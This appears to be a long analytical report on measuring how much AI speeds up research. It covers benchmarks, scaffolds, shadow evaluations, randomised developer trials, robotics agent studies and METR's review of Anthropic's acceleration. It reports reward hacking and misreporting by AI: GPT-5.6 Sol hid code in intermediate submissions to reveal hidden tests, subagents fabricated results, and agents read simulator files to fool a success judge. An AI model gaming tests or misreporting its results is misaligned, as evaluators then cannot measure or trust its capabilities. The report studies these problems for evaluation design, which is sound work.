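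On the corrected set of 39 tasks, which includes some new ones, the best agent scored 100% and the next four tied at 97.4%. Scores this close to the maximum show that the set is saturated. With only 39 tasks, the uncertainty around each score is larger than the gaps between them.

A model may also have been trained on the tasks, in which case it will score well even if it can't do the work. The usual check is to write new tasks and see whether scores drop. Nadgir and colleagues put together 19 from a different mix of fields, including physics and engineering, and the top five agents again scored close to the ceiling. This is some evidence against memorised answers, but it isn't strong, because a score of 89.5% on 19 tasks has a 95% interval from about 69% to 97%, so a moderate drop could easily go undetected. A company testing its own model can do better by searching the training data for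 the tasks.

Results can be even more misleading when testers change the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands, edit files and keep track of its work. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% on the corrected set with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, and 51.3% with another, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 82.1% with a third scaffold, OpenCode. A tester who switched scaffolds between testing two models could therefore report a 44-point improvement that came entirely from the scaffold.

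Running two series of experiments is better than keeping the old scaffold forever, because a scaffold that suits one model may severely limit the next. One series should hold the scaffold fixed, and the other should use the best scaffold available for each model. Whenever the scaffold changes, evaluators should also run the previous model with the new scaffold.

Cheating has caused the most trouble recently. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks used for its time horizon series and detected more cheating than from any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

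The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

None of these options is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look weaker than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding bugs in the test. Leaving it out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

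The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time of METR's measure at roughly four months, so the choice of scoring rule matters here as much as a year and a half of progress. The choice can also distort the trend if each new model cheats more than the last, because counting cheating as failure makes progress look too slow and counting it as success makes it look too fast.

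A tester should therefore pick the rule before the run and also publish the results under the other rules. Fixing the bugs helps, but it changes the tasks, so testers have to rerun older models on the repaired versions. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so those need to stay constant. These steps only address detected cheating.

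### Handing agents a whole research project

A fixed task comes with a goal and a score, but in much research someone has to decide which ideas are worth testing, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up and start again.

Some developers have tested this by submitting AI-written papers to ordinary peer review. In 2025, the AI Scientist-v2 system produced three manuscripts for a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference decisions depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also cheaply generate and submit dozens of papers, then mention only the one that was accepted.

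Kirgis and colleagues use what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent a generous budget and the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the structure and controllability of the personas language models take on, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer match what a model was built for. The authors wrote the question without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budget. Each agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPU credits, its own virtual machine and access to the open web. It could check its remaining budget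 at any time, delegate work to other agents, and send drafts to several AI reviewing tools.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, add a sixth day, and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other, objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal of that kind could work.

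Judging by the logs, the personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests that couldn't have shown much. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and none of the agents' own reviews recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

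Although the work was rejected, both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and both found some minor results interesting. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the outcome. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%, so rejection was not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about the engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Collecting predictions like this takes little effort and makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

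A better scaffold or model might have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. That agent did better in finding a real-world dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, tested its ideas on too little data and contributed nothing new. This makes the scaffold a less likely explanation for the failure, though the evidence is one run on one paper.

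The missing human baseline is a bigger gap. The original authors took months and used far more GPU time, so a good researcher with six days might have been rejected too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents left much of their budget unused, that they had only one question from each paper to answer, and that the graders mostly criticised poor choices rather than too few experiments. This is a good defence of their diagnosis, but we still don't know how a person would have done.

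A company could find out by giving the same question and budget to a researcher from another team, then having the experts grade both papers without knowing who wrote which. This would also help with another weakness of the study. The graders knew AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach.

### Why Anthropic's agents did so much better

In April 2026, Anthropic published a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over a total of 800 hours, at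 a cost of roughly $18,000.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could quickly find out that an idea was bad and try another. The agents in the shadow evaluation had only reviews to guide them, and they weren't good at working out which criticisms were fatal. Anthropic also admits that its result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, a common problem with ideas tuned to a score.

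How much this limits a company depends on how much of its research comes with such a number. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with people scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is like this. Neither experiment can show that, but the records of how researchers spend their time might.

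Anthropic has also tested research judgment in a way that takes fewer resources. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026.

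Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. On 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. But every new model can be tested on the same moments, so the trend across models is informative even if the percentages themselves aren't. As with Anthropic's automation index, people would need to check a sample of Claude's verdicts.

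### Repeating a project on the next model

A shadow evaluation is hard to repeat because each question only works until the paper on it comes out. The personas paper is already public, so the next round needs new questions. If the score then goes from 2 to 4, the model may have improved or the question may have been easier. A tester can separate the two by also running the previous model on the new questions. This doubles the cost of the runs and the grading, and the grading is harder to pay for because it takes experts days.

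Scores near the bottom of the scale also hide progress, because an agent could become much better at research and still get a 2. It would help to record smaller things, such as whether the agent ever restarted from scratch, how long it explored, and how the authors rated its first hypotheses.

Companies have an advantage in running these experiments because every internal project they finish gives them a research question whose answer is unpublished but known to their staff. To use the question as a test, they would have to keep the project's records out of the agent's reach and out of the next model's training data, which may be difficult in a company where agents can read almost everything.

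To cheat in this design, an agent would have to fool the experts with a paper that its experiments don't support. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant cheating. Five times, a subordinate agent made up or misreported results, and the main agent caught it each time. Technical problems were more common. The scaffold bug crashed one run 14 times and the other run five times, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context in each crash. Both runs failed in much the same way despite this difference, so the bug probably didn't decide the outcome.

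Selection bias is harder to rule out. Two papers by willing authors aren't a representative sample of AI research, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, which they disclose. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The company had deliberately limited the public version, Claude Fable 5, in its ability to do frontier AI research. An outsider who repeats the experiment on public models might measure the effect of such restrictions instead of the abilities available to the company's own staff.

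### Forbidding AI at random

Unlike the two designs so far, a randomised trial includes people working with AI, which is how most AI research happens. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that some researchers use "human uplift study" as another name for a randomised trial, although randomising is only one way of measuring uplift. The advantage of randomising is that people can't reserve AI for the tasks where they expect it to help.

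METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether they could use AI on each task. The developers recorded their screens, reported their hours, and earned $150 an hour.

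The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

That result is now dated. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, on large projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time against generalising from it. The gap between the developers' impressions of their speed and the measured times is still relevant when a company surveys its own staff.

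The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI couldn't make them look more productive by leading them to split one task into three. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the tasks assigned to the AI group happened to be a bit harder, and adjusting for the developers' time estimates reduced the slowdown to 19%. METR also checked for cheating, meaning the use of AI when it was forbidden, and found only three cases in 54 screen recordings.

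### When people won't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools and more people. Ten developers came back from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, and between them they completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
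| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks for which AI helps most were hard to keep in the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. One developer from the first trial said they wanted to help, "but also I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

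Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

A trial can greatly understate how much AI speeds up work if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. Without it, seven would take 2.4 hours each and three would take twenty hours each. AI makes the whole list 3.8 times faster, but if the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.2. The 3.8 isn't quite right either, because without AI the developer might never have attempted a twenty-hour task.

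New tools caused other problems. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work, such as its documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI, and comparing times doesn't capture that difference. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

METR lists several alternatives, including shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay, which might keep more people participating. Another is to assign each person to work either with or without AI for the whole experiment, so that nobody can hold back individual tasks, but this gives people even more reason to refuse to take part.

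The testers could also choose the tasks themselves, as Google did in a 2024 trial with 96 of its own engineers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that trial and estimates that AI cut the time on one complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. We can't learn much about current tools from a trial this old, but it shows that a company can run a randomised trial on its own staff and publish the result.

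Fixed tasks with a time limit can understate how much AI speeds people up. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small trial in which people reproduced the results of 20 published papers with or without an agent, and found a speed-up of about two times. A fifth of the sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit before the person had finished, while everyone with an agent finished in time. Someone who would have needed ten hours was recorded as taking three, so the true speed-up is probably larger. As AI improves, the time limit will affect more of the comparison, much as benchmark scores are capped at 100%.

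### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends on how much they vary and how small an effect the trial has to detect. Completion times are very uneven, so it's easier to work with their logarithms. The number needed in each arm (with AI and without) is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln *s*)²

where *s* is the true speed-up and σ is the standard deviation of the natural log of completion time. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real one.

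The table below assumes that a task takes one day on average with AI and that σ = 1, which means that about two-thirds of tasks take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. All these numbers are illustrative.

| True speed-up | Tasks in each arm | Extra working days in the no-AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 315 | 79 |
| 1.5x | 95 | 48 |
| 2x | 33 | 33 |
| 4x | 8 | 24 |

The formula is only approximate for very small groups, so nobody should really run a trial with eight tasks in each arm.

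Good time estimates can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. If we treat the tasks in METR's first trial as independent, the trial's interval implies that the variation left after adjusting for difficulty was probably closer to σ = 0.6. With that value, about 115 tasks in each arm would be enough to detect a 1.25x speed-up. Research tasks may vary more than two-hour coding tasks, though, so a company should measure the spread in a small pilot first.

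Assigning people instead of tasks to each arm raises the required number of tasks again, because one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. If each person does ten tasks and differences between people account for 20% of the variation, each arm needs 2.8 times as many tasks, or about 880 to detect a 1.25x speed-up.

METR's second trial was unreliable because developers held back some tasks, not because it was too small. It had around 400 tasks in each arm if they were split evenly, and adding a thousand more would not have made up for the missing ones.

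### What a control group costs a company

For a company, the main drawback of a control group is delayed work. The last column of the table gives the total delay, which falls as AI gets better. At a 1.25x speed-up, each task done without AI takes only an extra quarter of a day, but the trial needs 315 such tasks. At 2x, each takes an extra day, but the trial needs only 33. A company that repeated the 2x trial for four new models a year would lose 132 working days, a bit more than half a year of one person's time. That is small for an organisation with hundreds of researchers, though the loss would be five times as large if each task took a week with AI instead of a day.

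The delay could do far more harm if other people are waiting. A control task that delays a training run holds up the whole team and leaves expensive chips idle. The company can exclude such tasks before random assignment, but then the result doesn't cover its most urgent work. An employer can also require staff to take part, which METR couldn't, but it can't easily stop them from quietly saving the tasks they most want to use AI for until after the trial.

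Tracking how uplift changes between models takes much more data than measuring it once. Suppose uplift rises from 2x with one model to 2.5x with the next. Both estimates have error, so under the table's assumptions the company would need about 630 tasks in each arm of both trials to detect the difference.

Randomly assigning half of researchers' tasks to the new model and half to its predecessor would be less disruptive than making them do some tasks without AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part or hold tasks back. Detecting a 1.25x improvement would take 315 tasks with each model. The company could then multiply the results for successive models to estimate the total improvement. After three steps of 1.25x each, the estimate would be 1.95x, with a 95% interval from about 1.5x to 2.6x.

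The errors add up with each step, and the chain never shows how much faster people are than they would be without AI. To measure that, the company would still occasionally need a group working without AI, perhaps on fixed tasks whose results no one is waiting for.

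## Measuring AI systems that do robotics research

To measure how well an AI system does robotics research, the science and engineering that make robots work, we need to know who wrote a robot's software, how long that took, and how many approaches failed first. We can't learn this from the robot's success rate at a task, such as folding a towel correctly nine times out of ten.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLE-Bench* that existing robot benchmarks mainly score finished products such as policies. A policy is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. For example, testers use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, to compare how often different policies succeed.

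A model can be good at operating a robot and much worse at programming one. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. In one mode, the model practised and then wrote a program that controlled the robot during the test without further help from the model. In the other, the model looked at camera images and chose the movements live. GPT-6 Astra scored 41% with its programs and 88% live, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70% with its programs and 66% live. The two models' ranking therefore reversed between modes, though each score comes from one practice run per task and only five or ten test scenes.

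### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured work closer to engineering than to research. Anthropic randomly assigned eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, to two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own software, and finally without human steering.

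The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks, and the team without Claude finished six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Some of the advice online was wrong, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably made the measured gap smaller.

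Claude didn't help with every task. The team without it wrote its control program faster, but that program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's streamed video. The team with Claude also wrote about nine times as much code, and Anthropic thinks some of that code was a distraction.

Anthropic assigned people at random, but there was only one team with Claude and one without. Even if Claude had made no difference, one team would have been faster, and it could easily have been the one with Claude. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed the team without it more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

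*Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, June 2026) reported a second round in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes and 35 seconds on average over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361. Opus 4.1, the model from the first round, couldn't do any of the tasks alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

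Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but with poor control. The 19-fold advantage over the team with Claude therefore applies to connecting sensors and writing fairly standard software, not to making delicate contact with a moving object. The second round had no new human team, so it measured the model's capability rather than how much the model helps people.

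### Agents that write controllers and run experiments

According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), general-purpose coding agents only started working inside robot environments in 2026. Several studies have tested them since, and these studies differ in how much of the research the agent does.

The smallest job is writing a control program. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human programmers on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and handing an object from one arm to another. Seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years of robotics programming experience, wrote the human programs. These programs succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate on its first attempt.

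This comparison is a bit unfair to the models, since the people could test and debug their programs, while the models had one try without feedback. With feedback over several turns and a library of reusable code, the best system came close to the human results on several tasks. The models also did better when people had written high-level commands for them to use. Giving two models different commands would distort a comparison between them, just as giving them different scaffolds does.

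RLE-Bench covers more of robotics research, with 51 simulated tasks that include training policies, estimating an object's position from noisy sensors, and designing a mobile base that suits several robot arms. A separate program tests the agent's submitted work under conditions the agent hasn't seen. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were clearly ahead of the other nine combinations of model and software. The gaps were smaller in policy training, and no model made consistently sound decisions in mechanical design.

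The overall RLE score gives equal weight to four areas, including interactive control, which has tasks where the agent itself operates the robot. A new model could therefore score higher overall without getting any better at training policies. The separate scores for each area are better for tracking research ability.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave models four hours and a GPU to train a policy that would make a simulated robot stand up. The models chose the reward function (the rule that scores the robot's behaviour during training), the network design and the training schedule. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best policies, and results within the Claude family improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and again to Mythos Preview. On simpler control problems, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a controller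 directly.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) came nearest to letting agents run a physical robotics laboratory. Agents first used feedback from people to build the software that resets each task, detects success and keeps the robot within safe limits. They then worked without people, reading the literature, changing the training code, testing the result on real robots and studying the logs. On a fleet of up to eight robots, agents also copied each other's successful ideas.

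The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into holes and cutting a zip tie. But Xiao and colleagues count a trial as a success if the robot manages the task within eight retries. If eight tries were independent, a robot with a 44% chance of success on each would reach 99%. Real retries aren't independent, and recovering from mistakes is a useful skill, but this 99% isn't comparable with a first-try success rate from another study.

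### How real hardware changes the results

Xiao and colleagues had three agents work on pushing a T-shaped block into place. All three solved the task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and the movement of objects vary from trial to trial.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* had a similar result with a drone. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split the job of finding and following a person in an office into five programming tasks and simulated them so that it could repeat them quickly. It tested 15 models. Claude Fable 5 matched the baseline on four of the five tasks in at least one of ten simulations, and on three on average. On the real drone, it followed the person well but couldn't navigate between rooms, and once mistook a wall for a doorway. Errors in its 3D model of the office had carried over into navigation.

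Simulation reduces the time agents need on real robots. In *SimEX* (2026), a project by Amazon's robotics researchers, agents learned tasks such as folding towels and scanning barcodes with only 10 minutes on the real robot. They worked out procedures in a simulator that was only roughly accurate. Evaluators can also have agents work in simulation and reserve robot hours for checking the results, but they still need a real robot for those checks.

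Practice on real hardware can be misleading too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents had to reset the scene themselves between attempts, and their resets rarely produced the hardest starting positions. Six practice runs each ended with ten successes in a row. Only one of the resulting programs then succeeded on all ten scenes that a human operator set up, and two succeeded on only four.

Robots also wear out. The gripper pads on Wang and colleagues' robot wore through during practice. If a laboratory tests an older AI model with new pads and a newer one with worn pads, it may underestimate the improvement. Software tests don't have this problem, because every copy of the simulator is identical.

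Time is the biggest constraint, since a robot can run only one trial at a time. This kept Berman and colleagues from running many trials on their physical robot. Wang and colleagues' experiments total more than four years of agent running time, which is practical only because simulations can run in parallel. Adding robots saves time but uses each robot less efficiently. With eight robots instead of one, Xiao and colleagues cut the time for the block-pushing task from about five hours to two. This took about 16 robot-hours instead of five, and the robots spent a smaller share of their time running experiments.

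### Designing a sustained robotics experiment

A sustained robotics experiment has to keep the robots the same, as well as the tasks and scoring. Wang and colleagues' rules allow up to 12 hours of practice on each of five tasks, so we estimate that one run of one model takes up to 60 hours of robot time. Three runs each of a new model and its predecessor would take up to 360 hours, or 45 eight-hour days on one robot, not counting repairs.

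Three runs is a reasonable minimum because results can vary between runs with the same model and set-up. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, two such runs differed by 20.9 percentage points.

The laboratory could detect wear by running the same old control program at the start of every session. If the program's success rate falls from 90% to 70%, the robot or the room has changed, and the laboratory should repair the equipment before it tests anything else. It should also alternate between the old and new models instead of testing one for a month and then the other.

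Old models may not stay available. A provider retired one of the models Wang and colleagues were testing when it had done only 58 of the 105 tasks in a set. The laboratory should save the programs a model writes, because they still work after the model is retired, but they can't show how it would have handled a new task.

The safety rules have to stay the same as well. Xiao and colleagues stop a trial and count it as a failure when the robot leaves its safe range. If a laboratory later widened that range, scores could rise even if the model hadn't improved. If the range has to change, the laboratory should rerun the previous model, as it would with a new scaffold.

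A separate judge should decide what counts as success. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulated runs, Claude Opus 5 had to build its own success detector. Of the 699 attempts the detector marked as successful, 91% had failed. Agents also found ways around the separate judge that Wang and colleagues used elsewhere, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

The right human comparison depends on what the laboratory wants to measure. To measure uplift, it needs several teams with AI and several without, and new people each time, because anyone who has connected the robot once already knows how. To measure what a model can do alone, it can compare the model with a saved human solution. Andon Labs built its drone baseline with people who used coding agents, since engineers now rarely work without them. That baseline should stay fixed, because a new team each year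 would have better agents and set a harder baseline.

The experiment should also record what the success rate leaves out:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Robot hours spent on practice, tests, repairs and waiting | A model may look fast because it had more robots |
| Staff hours, including set-up and resets | People may be doing part of the research |
| Hints, approvals and emergency stops | A rescued trial is different from an unaided one |
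| Worn and broken parts | A model that succeeds by damaging the robot is expensive to use |
| Starting positions in practice and in the test | Easy starts make a program look reliable |

Emergency stops are common enough to count separately. In the first Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off. In Berman and colleagues' tests, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and sent the robot towards the glass, and someone had to stop it.

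### Who could run it

Anthropic has published the closest thing to a repeated series of measurements. Since the Claude 4 models, it has included a test in which the model trains a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's results, lists the highest scores as 19.48 for Opus 4.5, 20.96 for Opus 4.6 and 30.87 for Mythos Preview. But this is one task in simulation, and Mythos Preview has already passed the top human performance on it. Project Fetch used a real robot in two rounds, but only the first included a human comparison. None of these projects has yet repeated the same physical research tasks on successive models with new human teams each time.

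University laboratories have robots and robotics researchers, and can test any public model. Researchers at Harvard and Georgia Tech built RLE-Bench, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley worked with the chip company NVIDIA on ENPIRE. University laboratories will probably struggle to pay for technicians and spare parts after the first paper is out. Wang and colleagues also complain that each earlier project used its own rules, so nobody can compare the results.

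Robotics companies probably have the best equipment for long experiments, staff who already repair robots, and real engineering problems to use as tasks, but they have a commercial interest in the results. AI companies can test models before release, but they would be evaluating their own models. Anthropic avoided part of this problem in Project Pilot by having Andon Labs run the tests and keep the benchmark to itself.

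A standards body could write a shared protocol that specifies the robot, the wear limits, the safety rules and the definition of success, without needing to own a robot. The most practical arrangement is probably for a university laboratory or an independent tester to run such a protocol on public models, and for AI companies to let it test unreleased models on the same robots.

Secrecy might be less of an obstacle for robotics than for AI research, but there is little evidence for this. Wang and colleagues have released their code, as have Xiao and colleagues, so other laboratories can repeat their work. We can't infer from this how much robotics companies would reveal about their own research, and testing an unreleased model would still require its developer's permission.

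## Outside assessment from inside a company: METR at Anthropic

An outsider can check a company most easily by reading its argument and judging whether the evidence supports it. METR did this in May 2026 with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Half a year later, METR used Anthropic's internal data to produce and publish its own estimate of how much faster the company's models are improving.

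### Reviewing Anthropic's argument

Anthropic had argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Based only on the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed.

Several of the problems were in a survey of how staff used the model. METR wanted a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. With 20 people, for example, one answer is 5% of the total.

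METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The lack of reports is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a model has to be out for a while before such evidence exists, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release one. METR therefore asked Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which would show a change early.

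METR published its original review with an updated one, which covers changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. In the updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic, but it didn't judge whether the company was right to leave it out.

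A review like this can find a gap in an argument, but the company still chooses the question and much of the evidence. METR could point out that Anthropic had overlooked a speed-up short of full automation, but METR needed far more of the company's data to estimate its size.

### Eleven weeks with the company's data

METR got this data between August 12 and October 29, 2026. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop further acceleration.

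thezvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. The right-hand column below gives the most obvious use of each kind of data:

| Data | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores of internal models, with sample tasks | Whether models are improving faster |
| Computing used for training, by area | Whether more computing explains the change |
| Headcount, and which staff contributed to progress | Whether hiring explains it |
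| Past gains in the efficiency of algorithms, data and computing | Whether research itself has sped up |
| Code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys | How much staff use AI and what they think they gain |
| Documents on autonomous research contributions | Whether AI does any research by itself |

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered a wide range of topics agreed beforehand but excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant data because it was too sensitive.

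Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring acceleration. Their help probably prevented many misunderstandings, since an outsider can easily misread an internal metric. It also made METR dependent on the company it was assessing for some of the analysis as well as the data.

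According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews, so the benchmark scores for those models are Anthropic's own. A future assessor could check such scores fairly easily by rerunning a small random sample of the benchmarks.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages to redact before publication. The study is separate from the employee-level access that six METR staff received in October, which CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes.

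### What "1.9 times as fast" means

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year:

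| Date | Index | Rise over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 100 | |
| October 2024 | 110 | 10 |
| October 2025 | 120 | 10 |
| October 2026 | 139 | 19 |

The acceleration is the new rate of improvement divided by the old one, 19/10 = 1.9. At the old rate, the last 19 points would have taken 1.9 years, so METR can describe the past year as roughly two years of historical progress. This doesn't mean the newest model is 1.9 times as good as its predecessor, since its score is only about 16% higher than the score a year earlier.

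The date assigned to each model affects these rates. METR had the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. With public release dates alone, a model that a company used internally for six months before release would seem to have arrived six months later than it did.

The 95% interval corresponds to between 15 and 28 points a year in the example. Brinsa points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include or how to build the index. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

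This assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. If 100 tasks are ordered by difficulty, one model might solve the first 50, the next model the first 60, and the one after that the first 70. The two improvements are equal only if difficulty rises as much from tasks 51–60 to tasks 61–70 as it does from tasks 41–50 to tasks 51–60. If it rises more steeply among the harder tasks, the second improvement is larger and progress has sped up, even though the number of tasks each model solves is the same in both cases.

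Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so METR can't tell from the data which assumption is right. A figure of 1.1 would leave hardly any acceleration to explain. But Rodriguez reports that METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the set of models, and almost every version still gave a figure of around two. So 1.1 is possible but looks like an outlier.

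METR's overall judgment also draws on evidence the public can't see. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x, and this wider range reflects its uncertainty better than the 95% interval does.

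### How METR got to 80%

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR reached this subjective estimate partly by ruling out other causes and partly from evidence of how researchers use AI.

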